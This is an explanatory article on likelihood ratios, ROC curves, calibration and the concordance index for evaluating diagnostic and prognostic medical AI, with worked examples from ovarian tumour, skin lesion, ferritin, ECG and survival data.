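# Likelihood ratios and the concordance index in the evaluation of medical AI

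## Tests, risk scores and patient follow-up

Researchers use the likelihood ratio and the concordance index to judge medical tests and prediction models, including those built with artificial intelligence (AI). A likelihood ratio measures how much a test result should shift the odds that a patient has a disease. The concordance index, or C-index, measures how often a model comparing two patients assigns the higher risk to the one who falls ill or dies first.

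Likelihood ratios are used mostly in diagnosis, which is determining whether a disease is present now, while the C-index is used mostly in prognosis, which is predicting what will happen to a patient and when. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, also distinguishes between diagnostic and prognostic models. It applies the same rules to older regression formulas and to machine learning, since a doctor who receives a risk of 12% has the same questions about it whichever method produced it.

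### Test results and diagnoses

To evaluate a diagnostic test, researchers compare each patient's result with a reference standard, a procedure whose answer they accept as the truth about whether the patient has the disease. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, checked an AI system's readings of chest X-rays against CT scans taken within four hours of the X-rays. Some reference standards are weaker. In the nine studies of AI for skin lesions that Nirula, Gupta and Aldridge (2026) pooled in *How good are artificial intelligence tools at identifying benign skin lesions?*, dermatologists took biopsies of the lesions they found suspicious and diagnosed the others as benign on clinical grounds. A cancer that the dermatologist overlooked would therefore count as benign, and an AI tool that flagged it would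 seem to be wrong.

Once researchers know both facts, they can sort the patients into a two-by-two table. The table below shows results for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) used data on 894 women and counted a result as positive when the estimated probability was 10% or higher.

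| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (10% or higher) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Negative (below 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the disease (434 of 894, or 49%). The columns give sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive (414 of 434, or 95%), and specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative (296 of 460, or 64%). At this threshold ADNEX misses few cancers, but more than a third of the women with benign tumours test positive.

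When a test result comes back, the doctor does not yet know whether the tumour is malignant. The table's rows, which group patients by result rather than by disease, show how likely that is. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease, here 414 of 578, or 72%. The negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who are free of it, here 296 of 316, or 94%.

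Predictive values depend heavily on how common the disease is. Mandell's *Understanding Medical Tests and Test Results*, a chapter of the Merck Manual, gives the example of a urine dipstick test for urinary tract infection, with an assumed sensitivity of 71% and specificity of 85%. If 300 of 1,000 women have an infection, 213 of the 318 positive results are correct, a positive predictive value of 67%. If 50 of the 1,000 have one, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of only 20%, because about 143 of the 950 uninfected women test positive, compared with about 36 of the infected women. The negative predictive value rises from 87% to 98%.

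For this reason doctors distinguish a patient's pre-test probability of disease from the post-test probability. They estimate the pre-test probability before the result arrives, using symptoms, medical history and how common the disease is among similar patients. The post-test probability is the estimate once the result is known. If a doctor knows only that a woman belongs to the ADNEX group, her pre-test probability of cancer is 49%. Her post-test probability is 72% after a positive result and 6% after a negative one.

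### Odds

Likelihood ratios act on odds, so it helps to be able to move between odds and probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = probability / (1 − probability)

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, often written 1:1. A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, and a probability of 10% to odds of 1:9, or 0.11. For rare diseases, the probability and the odds are almost equal (1% corresponds to odds of 0.0101). The difference grows as the probability rises, so 90% corresponds to odds of 9 and 99% to odds of 99.

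Odds can also be read from the table as the ratio of two counts. Before the test, the odds of cancer among the 894 women were 434 to 460, or 0.94. Among those with a positive result, they were 414 to 164, or 2.52. Dividing 2.52 by 3.52 again gives the positive predictive value, 0.72.

### Scores and thresholds

Most AI tools produce a number on a continuous scale rather than a yes or no, and somebody has to choose the threshold for a positive result. The chest X-ray system that Damar and Yaman tested scores each of eight findings from 1 to 100, and its manufacturer set the threshold so that scores above 50 are positive. Such a score may look like a probability without being one. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, studied a commercial tool that scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 for suspicion of breast cancer. The score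 reflects the algorithm's certainty relative to an internal training database, so a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of cancer.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but can miss more cancers. Blum and colleagues had 11,773 mammograms from a Siemens device, 74 of them from women with cancer. At a threshold of 23, the tool flagged 67 of the 74 cancers (90.5% sensitivity) with a specificity of 76.9%. At a threshold of 37, it flagged 65 (87.8% sensitivity), and specificity rose to 87.6%. The higher threshold therefore missed two more cancers but gave roughly 1,250 fewer women a false alarm. Choosing between the two thresholds requires a medical judgment about how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms.

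Studies also differ in how they pick the threshold, which makes their sensitivities hard to compare. Of nine mammography studies in the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, three set the threshold to match a human reader's specificity and four took a cut-off from the vendor or the model itself. The other two chose the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) on the same data they used to measure performance, which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Blum and colleagues did the same because they had too few cancers to set some aside for a separate check, so their percentages are probably somewhat too high.

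Every threshold has its own two-by-two table, and so its own sensitivity and specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all these pairs, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, on the horizontal axis. When the threshold is above every patient's score, everyone tests negative, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner, where both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, more patients test positive, both with and without the disease, and the curve climbs to the top right corner, where everyone tests positive. The two Siemens thresholds are two points on one such curve. The threshold of 37 has a false positive rate of 12.4% and a sensitivity of 87.8%, and the threshold of 23 has a false positive rate of 23.1% and a sensitivity of 90.5%. A good test's curve rises steeply at first and passes close to the top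 left corner.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with the disease score 80 and 40, and three without it score 60, 30 and 10. The patient with the disease has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 40 and 60, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half. The review *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that the area is equivalent to the Wilcoxon statistic, a much older way of comparing two groups by ranking their members.

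An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every patient with the disease has a higher score than every patient without it. Van Calster and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 for ADNEX. The 434 women with cancer and 460 without form 199,640 pairs, and ADNEX gave the woman with cancer the higher estimated probability in about 182,000 of them. People sometimes confuse the AUROC with the share of patients the model classifies correctly, which for ADNEX was 79% (710 of 894 women) at the 10% threshold.

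### Following patients over time

A prognostic model predicts whether something will happen to a patient within a given time. Sybil, for example, estimates a person's risk of lung cancer from a chest CT scan, with a separate figure for each horizon from one year to six. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reports a hospital study in which patients later found to have lung cancer had a median one-year score of 0.031, compared with 0.011 for the other patients. No reference standard available on the day of the scan could have checked a six-year prediction, so researchers have to follow the patients and record what happens.

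The basic quantity in such data is the event time, the time from a defined starting point, such as diagnosis, to the event of interest, such as death or relapse. For many patients, researchers never observe it. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, describe three ways this happens: the study closes before the patient has had the event, the patient loses contact with the study, or another event makes further follow-up impossible. Statisticians call all three censoring. A censored patient still provides information. If a woman joined a study two years before it closed and was alive at the end, her survival time is unknown but longer than two years.

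Simple counts are a poor summary of such data. Clark and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer trial in which 70 of 86 patients (81%) relapsed after radiotherapy alone and 54 of 78 (69%) after radiotherapy with chemotherapy. These proportions don't show how long patients stayed well before relapsing. The median time to relapse was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with the combination.

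A survival curve puts the time back. It plots S(t), the probability of remaining free of the event up to time t, and it starts at 1 and steps down as events occur. The usual way to estimate it is the Kaplan–Meier method. At each time when somebody has the event, the method multiplies the curve's current height by the share of patients still under observation who come through:

S(after the event) = S(before the event) × (1 − d/n)

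Here d is the number of patients who have the event at that time and n is the number under observation just before it. Suppose a study has ten patients. One dies in month 2, and the curve falls to 9/10. Another moves away in month 3, which leaves the curve unchanged but reduces the number under observation to eight. When one of those eight dies in month 5, the curve falls to 0.9 × 7/8, or 0.79. Counting the patient who moved away as a survivor would have given 0.80, and leaving that patient out altogether would have given 0.78. The difference is small with one censored patient but can be large with hundreds.

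The method assumes that patients who leave the study are as likely to have the event later as those who stay. Clark and colleagues warn that the assumption fails when, for instance, patients withdraw because their condition is getting worse.

Clark and colleagues' other example is a group of 825 women with ovarian cancer in Edinburgh. The group's survival curve stood at 0.29 five years after diagnosis, so a woman in the group had a 29% chance of living at least five years.

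A Kaplan–Meier curve describes a group of patients who have already been followed up. Some prognostic models produce a similar curve for a single new patient, called a predicted survival curve, from which a doctor can read a probability for any date within its range. Others produce only a risk score, a number that is higher for patients predicted to have the event sooner. A risk score alone ranks patients, which is enough to compute a C-index, but it does not give a patient's probability of being alive in five years.

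### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model separates or orders patients by risk. The AUROC measures it for outcomes that are either present or absent, and the C-index extends the idea to event times. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have or develop the event. The usual check is a calibration plot, with predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of events on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal mean that the two agree, and points below it mean that the model overestimates risk.

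A model can have good discrimination and poor calibration. Van Calster and colleagues compare two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, NICE Framingham and QRISK2–2011, which an earlier study had tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The two discriminated almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.776 and 0.771 respectively, but QRISK2–2011 was well calibrated while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. Doctors at the time commonly offered treatment when the ten-year risk reached 20%. At that threshold, QRISK2–2011 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. Many of the additional men would have been selected only because NICE Framingham overestimated their risk.

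The AUROC is unaffected by this kind of error because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, as Van Calster and colleagues suggest, a woman who almost certainly has cancer would get an estimate below 1%, but the AUROC would still be 0.91. A model can also be calibrated without discriminating. If it assigned all 894 women the same 49%, it would match the observed frequency in that group exactly, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

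Researchers check discrimination much more often than calibration. Of the 196 studies in *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer*, 163 reported a C-index and 49 reported any measure of calibration.

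## What a likelihood ratio measures

A likelihood ratio compares how common a test result is among people with a disease and among people without it. If 60% of patients with the disease get a certain result and 5% of those without it do, the ratio for that result is 12. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, describe a separate ratio for each possible result, so a test that comes back either positive or negative has two:

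LR+ = P(positive | disease) / P(positive | no disease) = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

LR− = P(negative | disease) / P(negative | no disease) = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "among people with". At the 10% threshold, ADNEX's sensitivity of 95.4% and specificity of 64.3% give an LR+ of 2.7 and an LR− of 0.07. A result with a ratio above 1 raises the probability of disease, and a result with a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, because the result is equally common in people with and without the disease.

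### From pre-test to post-test odds

A doctor who has a test result wants the reverse of sensitivity, the probability of disease in someone with that result. Bayes' theorem, which dates from 1763, converts one into the other. For a patient with result r, it gives

P(disease | r) = P(r | disease) × P(disease) / P(r)

P(no disease | r) = P(r | no disease) × P(no disease) / P(r)

Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, divide the upper equation by the lower one. P(r), the overall frequency of the result, cancels:

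P(disease | r) / P(no disease | r) = [P(disease) / P(no disease)] × [P(r | disease) / P(r | no disease)]

The left side is the odds of disease once the result is known. On the right, the first bracket holds the odds before the test and the other holds the likelihood ratio. In words:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

For the ADNEX group, multiplying the pre-test odds of 0.94 by the LR+ of 2.68 gives post-test odds of 2.52, the same as a direct count of the women with positive results gives. This calculation works only with odds; multiplying the pre-test probability of 49% by 2.68 would give an impossible 131%.

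Doctors began using likelihood ratios in the second half of the 1970s. Abushouk (2016), in *Evolution of Fagan's Nomogram; a Commentary*, traces the best-known aid to a letter that Terry Fagan published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 1975. Fagan's nomogram is a chart with three vertical scales, for the pre-test probability, the likelihood ratio and the post-test probability. The doctor lays a ruler across the first two values and reads the answer where it crosses the last scale. This works because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

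ln(post-test odds) = ln(pre-test odds) + ln(likelihood ratio)

With the chart, doctors don't have to convert between odds and probabilities. They may still have to calculate the likelihood ratio themselves because, as Abushouk notes, most publications describe tests by their sensitivity and specificity.

### An example from skin cancer

The nine studies of AI for skin lesions that Nirula and colleagues pooled covered 43,422 lesions, of which 17,008 were malignant. The pooled sensitivity was 89% and the pooled specificity 82%, with an LR+ of 5.02 and an LR− of 0.14. (Dividing 0.89 by 0.18 gives 4.94, because the published percentages are rounded.)

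Suppose a doctor thinks a mole has a 5% chance of being malignant. The pre-test odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. A positive result multiplies the odds by 5.02, giving 0.264, which is a probability of 0.264/1.264, or 21%. A negative result multiplies them by 0.14, giving 0.0074, which is a probability of 0.7%. Counting moles gives about the same result for a positive test. Of 1,000 such moles, 50 are malignant. The AI flags about 45 of those and about 171 of the 950 benign ones, so roughly one in five flagged moles is malignant.

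| Pre-test probability | Pre-test odds | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 21% | 0.7% |
| 39% (the share of malignant lesions in the nine studies) | 0.64 | 76% | 8% |
| 50% | 1 | 83% | 12% |

The same positive result therefore leaves one mole probably benign and another probably malignant, depending on what the doctor had reason to believe beforehand.

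Deeks and Altman regard ratios above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence in most circumstances. The pooled skin tools meet neither threshold. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a meta-analysis of AI for detecting macular degeneration in retinal photographs, found an LR+ of 12.22 and an LR− of 0.10, close to both thresholds. For older tests, Unbound Medicine's *Odds-Likelihood Ratios* lists an LR+ of 24 and an LR− of 0.01 for a troponin blood test for a heart attack, and 3.5 and 0.45 for an exercise electrocardiogram for coronary artery disease. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because a ratio of 10 raises a probability of 50% to 91% but a probability of 1% to only 9%.

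A pooled ratio also combines tools that perform very differently. The LR+ in the nine skin studies, calculated from each study's sensitivity and specificity, ranges from 2.7 to 16. At a pre-test probability of 5%, a positive result would mean a 12% chance of cancer with the lowest LR+ and a 46% chance with the highest. A clinic therefore needs the ratio for the specific tool it has bought.

### Predictive values, the diagnostic odds ratio and the likelihood-ratio test

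Deeks and Altman warn that predictive values rarely apply outside the study that produced them, because these values change with prevalence. The likelihood ratio separates the evidence from the test from the pre-test probability, so a doctor can set that probability for each patient.

Prevalence does not appear in the formula for either ratio. *Class Likelihood Ratios to measure classification performance*, from the machine learning library scikit-learn, illustrates this with a model trained on simulated data in which half the people had the disease. Across six simulated test populations with prevalences from 20% to 90%, the model's LR+ stayed between 4.2 and 4.5 and its LR− between 0.19 and 0.21. The simulation generated sick and healthy people in the same way each time, but real groups of patients can differ in how severe or typical their disease is, and this can change the ratios.

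The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) is LR+ divided by LR−. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) describes it as a single indicator of accuracy, with larger values being better. In a two-by-two table it equals

DOR = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives)

Nirula and colleagues report a DOR of 36.88. A test with a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 97% would have almost the same DOR, with an LR+ of about 18 and an LR− of about 0.48. That test would be much better than the skin tools at confirming cancer and much worse at ruling it out. The DOR doesn't show this difference, and a doctor can't use it to update a patient's odds.

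The likelihood-ratio test of general statistics is a separate procedure with a confusingly similar name. It compares two models fitted to the same data when the smaller model is a special case of the larger one. A researcher might fit one model that predicts stroke from age and another that predicts it from age and blood pressure. The likelihood of each model is the probability it assigns to the data actually observed, and the test statistic is

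2 × [ln(likelihood of the larger model) − ln(likelihood of the smaller model)]

Diagnostic likelihood ratios and the likelihood ratio test both compare the probability of some data under two hypotheses. In diagnosis, the data are one patient's test result, and the hypotheses are that the patient has the disease or does not. The likelihood ratio test compares nested models, such as a model with blood pressure and the same model without it, and a large value is evidence that blood pressure improves the fit. The names are so similar that Marill and Friedman (2019) warn users of *bootLR*, a program for diagnostic likelihood ratios, that it does not carry out the test on nested models. When a paper about a prediction model gives a likelihood ratio with a p-value, the ratio usually comes from the statistical test.

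### What a single threshold loses

Turning a score into "positive" or "negative" loses some of the information in the score. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 people with a disease and 1,000 people without it the following scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | With the disease | Without the disease | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 400 | 20 | 0.40/0.02 = 20 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 400 | 180 | 0.40/0.18 = 2.2 |
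| Below 0.5 | 200 | 800 | 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 |

With a single threshold at 0.5, 800 people with the disease and 200 without it test positive, and the LR+ is 4. This is the average of the two bands' likelihood ratios, 20 and 2.2, weighted by the number of healthy people in each band. The average is much closer to 2.2 because 180 of the 200 healthy people who test positive are in the middle band.

Suppose two patients each have a pre-test probability of 10%, but one scores 0.95 and the other 0.6. If the tool reports only "positive", the doctor will put both at 31%. With the ratio for each band, the probability is 69% for the first patient and 20% for the second. A doctor might well send the first for a biopsy and watch the second.

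An interval likelihood ratio is the likelihood ratio for one band of scores. To calculate it, researchers need only the share of each group whose scores fall in the band. *Interval likelihood ratios* (2003), an article for emergency physicians, recommends that authors and journals report these ratios whenever a test produces a continuous result.

A blood test for iron deficiency shows how much this can matter with real patients. The test measures ferritin, a protein that stores iron and whose concentration in the blood falls when the body runs short. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (1992), in *Laboratory Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, combined data on 2,579 patients from studies that used bone marrow examination as the reference standard.

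| Serum ferritin (µg/L) | Iron-deficient | Not iron-deficient | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | 474 | 20 | 51.85 |
| 15 to 24 | 117 | 29 | 8.83 |
| 25 to 34 | 58 | 50 | 2.54 |
| 35 to 44 | 36 | 43 | 1.83 |
| 45 to 99 | 76 | 308 | 0.54 |
| 100 or more | 48 | 1,320 | 0.08 |

If a laboratory called every ferritin result below 45 positive, 685 of the 809 iron-deficient patients and 142 of the 1,770 others would test positive. The LR+ would be 10.6, which is strong evidence by the usual rule of thumb. For a patient with a ferritin of 40 and a pre-test probability of 30%, that LR+ would give an 82% chance of iron deficiency. The likelihood ratio for that patient's own ferritin band is 1.83, which gives a 44% chance. A patient with a ferritin of 10 and the same pre-test probability has a 96% chance.

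Guyatt and colleagues also examined other blood tests, and their results show that a mediocre test can occasionally give strong evidence. Transferrin saturation, another measure of iron in the blood, had an AUROC of only 0.74, against 0.95 for ferritin. Yet 24% of the iron-deficient patients had a saturation below 5%, compared with 2% of the others, so the likelihood ratio for that band was 10.5. Most patients had middling values, with ratios between 0.4 and 2.5. An AUROC averages over all these patients, so it is a poor guide to how much one patient's result changes the odds of iron deficiency.

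### Likelihood ratios on the ROC curve

The slope of a straight line between any two points on the ROC curve is the rise in sensitivity divided by the rise in the false positive rate, which is a likelihood ratio. Every likelihood ratio is the slope of such a line. In the example with 1,000 people in each group, the curve has points at (0, 0), (0.02, 0.40), (0.20, 0.80) and (1, 1), where the first number is the false positive rate. The lines between neighbouring points have slopes of 20, 2.2 and 0.25, which are the likelihood ratios of the three bands. The line from (0, 0) to (0.20, 0.80) has a slope of 4, which is the LR+ at the threshold of 0.5. The line from (0.20, 0.80) to (1, 1) has a slope of 0.25, which is the LR− at that threshold.

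As the bands narrow, the segment becomes a tangent, a line that touches the curve at one point. Its slope is the likelihood ratio for one exact score. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh complain that authors have repeatedly confused this slope with the LR+, and they give a hypothetical example in which the two differ widely. Fasting blood sugar is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 89.7 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 5.0 in healthy people, and a mean of 99.7 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 7.2 in people with diabetes. A threshold of 98 mg/dL then has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, which gives an LR+ of 12.

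The LR+ of 12 applies to everyone with a reading at or above 98 as a group, including people with readings of 110 or 120, who almost certainly have diabetes. A reading of exactly 98 is only 2.68 times as common in people with diabetes as in healthy people. If the pre-test probability is 10%, knowing only that a patient tested positive raises the probability of diabetes to 57%, while knowing that the reading was exactly 98 raises it to 23%. For readings between 93 and 98, the ratio is 1.17, so they barely change the probability.

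Researchers can seldom measure the ratio for an exact score, because few patients have the same score. They have to either assume a shape for the two distributions, as in the blood sugar example, or group the scores into bands. Guyatt and colleagues used both methods, grouping ferritin values into bands for the table and fitting smooth curves that give a ratio for any value. They fitted a separate curve for patients with inflammatory and certain other diseases, in whom the test performed differently.

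### Confidence intervals

A study gives an estimate of a likelihood ratio, and an estimate from a small study can be far off. Researchers express the uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. *Likelihood ratios with confidence* (Simel, Samsa and Matchar, 1991) argued that studies should report these intervals for likelihood ratios as well as for sensitivity and specificity.

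The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio. A likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so its errors are lopsided, and taking the logarithm makes them more nearly symmetrical. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, the standard error for a positive result is

SE = √[1/TP − 1/(TP + FN) + 1/FP − 1/(FP + TN)]

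and the interval runs from LR+ / e^(1.96 × SE) to LR+ × e^(1.96 × SE). For the LR−, FN takes the place of TP in the first fraction, and TN takes the place of FP in the third.

The precision of a likelihood ratio depends mostly on the smallest count in its formula. Deeks and Altman give data on smoking and obstructive airway disease in which 42 of 148 patients with the disease, but only 2 of 144 without it, had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 40 years or more. The likelihood ratio is 20.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 to 82.8. The interval is wide almost entirely because only 2 patients without the disease had smoked that much. Narrow bands at the extremes of a score often have this problem, because few healthy people have the results that would be most convincing.

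A study of electrocardiograms (ECGs) illustrates the limits of a small sample. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, used ECGs from 36 patients whom doctors had sent for emergency angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Angiography had found a blocked artery in 24 of them and none in the other 12. The readers were Queen of Hearts (a neural network built for this task), two general-purpose language models, five emergency specialists and five doctors in training. The study used the majority answer from each group of doctors.

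| Reader | Blocked arteries found (of 24) | False positives (of 12) | LR+ (95% interval) | LR− (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 23 | 4 | 2.88 (1.29–6.43) | 0.06 (0.01–0.44) |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 13 | 1 | 6.50 (0.96–44.00) | 0.50 (0.31–0.80) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 6 | 1.17 (0.60–2.26) | 0.83 (0.40–1.74) |
| Emergency specialists | 16 | 1 | 8.00 (1.20–53.37) | 0.36 (0.20–0.66) |
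| Doctors in training | 15 | 6 | 1.25 (0.66–2.38) | 0.75 (0.35–1.61) |

For Queen of Hearts, the standard error is √(1/23 − 1/24 + 1/4 − 1/12), or 0.41. Since e^(1.96 × 0.41) is about 2.24, the interval runs from 2.88/2.24 to 2.88 × 2.24.

On the point estimates, a "yes" from the specialists is much stronger evidence than a "yes" from Queen of Hearts. But the specialists' ratio of 8.00 depends on a single false positive, and a second would have halved it to 4.00. For a patient with a pre-test probability of 50%, the specialists' interval corresponds to a post-test probability of 55% to 98%. ChatGPT's interval includes 1, so the data are consistent with its "yes" carrying no information. The study provides better evidence about missed cases, because it included twice as many patients with a blocked artery as without one. Queen of Hearts missed one and the specialists missed eight, a difference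 in sensitivity that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.016).

Akar and colleagues also had to avoid overstating their sample size. They gave each ECG to each language model five times, and the answers often varied. Counting the 180 readings as 180 patients would have made the intervals less than half as wide on the logarithmic scale, even though the study had no more patients. They instead used each model's majority answer for each ECG, which kept the count at 36.

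A large sample doesn't always give a narrow interval. Nirula and colleagues had 43,422 lesions, but their LR+ of 5.02 has an interval of 3.69 to 6.82. Their model allows the true sensitivity and specificity to differ between studies, so the average across only nine studies remains uncertain however many lesions each one contains. At a pre-test probability of 5%, the interval corresponds to a post-test probability between 16% and 26%.

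The logarithmic method fails when a study has no false positives, because the LR+ is then infinite, with 0 in its denominator, and the standard error contains 1/0. Such a study shows only that false positives are uncommon enough for none to have occurred in it, not that a positive result makes the disease certain, as an infinite LR+ would imply. If the specialists had made no false positives among the 12 patients without a blocked artery, their underlying false positive rate could still have been as high as 26%. With a sensitivity of 67%, their LR+ would then be only 2.5.

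In *Estimating Negative Likelihood Ratio Confidence When Test Sensitivity is 100%*, Marill, Chang and colleagues (2015) address the reverse problem, a study with no false negatives, in which the LR− is 0. They argue that the upper end of the interval is then the figure to look at, because it shows the least that a negative result can be expected to lower the odds of disease. Their method starts from the lowest true sensitivity that would still produce a sample with no false negatives at least half the time. For 100 patients with the disease, that is 99.31%, since 0.9931¹⁰⁰ is about 0.5. A computer then simulates thousands of samples from a population with that sensitivity, draws the results of people without the disease from the real data, and calculates the LR− each time.

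With 100 patients in each group, no false negatives and a specificity of 60%, the new method gave an upper limit of 0.048 for the LR−. The other methods gave limits between 0.057 and 0.073. Swapping the two groups and taking reciprocals gives lower limits for the LR+ of a test with no false positives among 100 healthy people and a sensitivity of 60%. These are about 14 by the most cautious method and 21 by the new one.

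An LR+ can also be undefined. If a model calls everybody healthy, it has no true or false positives, and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. The scikit-learn developers caution against reading this as an infinite ratio, and their software returns a warning instead of a number. The LR− still shows that the model fails to distinguish sick people from healthy ones, because everyone tests negative with or without the disease and the ratio is exactly 1.

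## What the concordance index measures

Harrell, Califf and colleagues developed the C-index in *Evaluating the yield of medical tests* (1982) to measure how much information a test provides about an individual patient, especially one with a chronic disease. They argued that such a test is best judged by what it adds to the prognosis beyond the medical history, physical examination and routine procedures. They found that the treadmill exercise test, used for people with suspected coronary artery disease, added surprisingly little to basic clinical measurements.

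The paper had more than 3,200 citations by autumn 2023, about 1,400 of them since 2020 (Henderson, Manevski and colleagues, 2024, *A cautionary note on two measures of explained variation in survival analysis*). *Evaluating Survival Models*, a guide to the scikit-survival software library, calls the C-index the most frequently used measure of survival models.

### The definition and Harrell's estimator

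Take two patients at random, i and j, and suppose that i has the event first. The C-index is the probability that the model gave i the higher risk:

C = P(risk of i > risk of j | i has the event before j)

This is a probability for a whole population, in which every patient's event time is known. In a real study some patients are censored, so researchers have to estimate it. Harrell's estimator is a simple proportion:

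C = concordant pairs / comparable pairs

A pair is comparable if the data show which patient had the event first. It is concordant if that patient also had the higher predicted risk, and discordant if that patient had the lower one. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *The C-index Multiverse*, write the same proportion as a formula:

C = Σ δᵢ × I(tᵢ < tⱼ) × I(rᵢ > rⱼ) / Σ δᵢ × I(tᵢ < tⱼ)

Both sums run over all ordered pairs of patients. Here t is the time of a patient's event or censoring, and r is the predicted risk. The symbol δᵢ equals 1 if patient i had the event and 0 if i was censored, while I(...) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The bottom line therefore counts the comparable pairs, and the top line counts those in which the model had the order right. (Tied times and tied risks need extra rules, which vary between programs.)

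### Which pairs count

The formula contains δᵢ but no δⱼ because the patient with the shorter time must have had the event, while the other patient need not have. If one woman dies in year 2 and another is still alive when she leaves the study in year 3, the second outlived the first, whatever happened to her later.

A pair is unusable if one patient is censored before the other has the event. *The concordance statistic and the Cox model* (Therneau and Watson, 2017) gives the example of one patient censored at 10 years and another who has the event at 12. The first patient might have had the event at 11 years or might still be well at 20. Two censored patients are never comparable, because neither has a known event time. Therneau and Watson describe concordance as an old idea in statistics. Harrell and colleagues changed it by counting only the pairs that censored data can put in order.

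### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts the risk of a heart attack for five patients, whom researchers then follow for up to five years.

| Patient | End of follow-up | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | Heart attack at year 1 | 0.9 |
| B | Heart attack at year 2 | 0.4 |
| C | Censored at year 3 | 0.6 |
| D | Heart attack at year 4 | 0.5 |
| E | Censored at year 5 | 0.1 |

Five patients form ten pairs.

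| Pair | Earlier event | Predicted risks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 0.9 and 0.4 | Concordant |
| A and C | A | 0.9 and 0.6 | Concordant |
| A and D | A | 0.9 and 0.5 | Concordant |
| A and E | A | 0.9 and 0.1 | Concordant |
| B and C | B | 0.4 and 0.6 | Discordant |
| B and D | B | 0.4 and 0.5 | Discordant |
| B and E | B | 0.4 and 0.1 | Concordant |
| C and D | Unknown | 0.6 and 0.5 | Not comparable |
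| C and E | Unknown | 0.6 and 0.1 | Not comparable |
| D and E | D | 0.5 and 0.1 | Concordant |

Six of the eight comparable pairs are concordant, so the C-index is 6/8, or 0.75. Both errors involve patient B, whom the model ranked as lower risk than C and D. If B's score had been 0.7, all eight pairs would have been concordant.

The two unusable pairs could have raised or lowered the index. If C had gone on to have a heart attack halfway through year 4, before D, both pairs would have been concordant and the index would have been 8/10, or 0.80. If C's heart attack had come half a year after D's, C and D would have been discordant and the index would have been 7/10, or 0.70. Harrell's estimator leaves such pairs out, whereas a later version by Uno and colleagues gives extra weight to some of the remaining pairs to compensate.

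### What the values mean

A C-index of 1 means the model ordered every comparable pair correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. A model that gives all patients the same prediction also scores 0.5 if pairs with tied risks count as half correct. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) uses this convention so that a Kaplan–Meier curve, which does not distinguish between patients, scores exactly 0.5.

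A value below 0.5 means that the model ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly, but the cause may be an error in the calculation. Many scores rise with risk, so a high score goes with a short survival time. In *Concordance*, Therneau and Atkinson warn that users of their software may have to tell it to reverse the order. Without that step, the C-index for the five patients would be 0.25.

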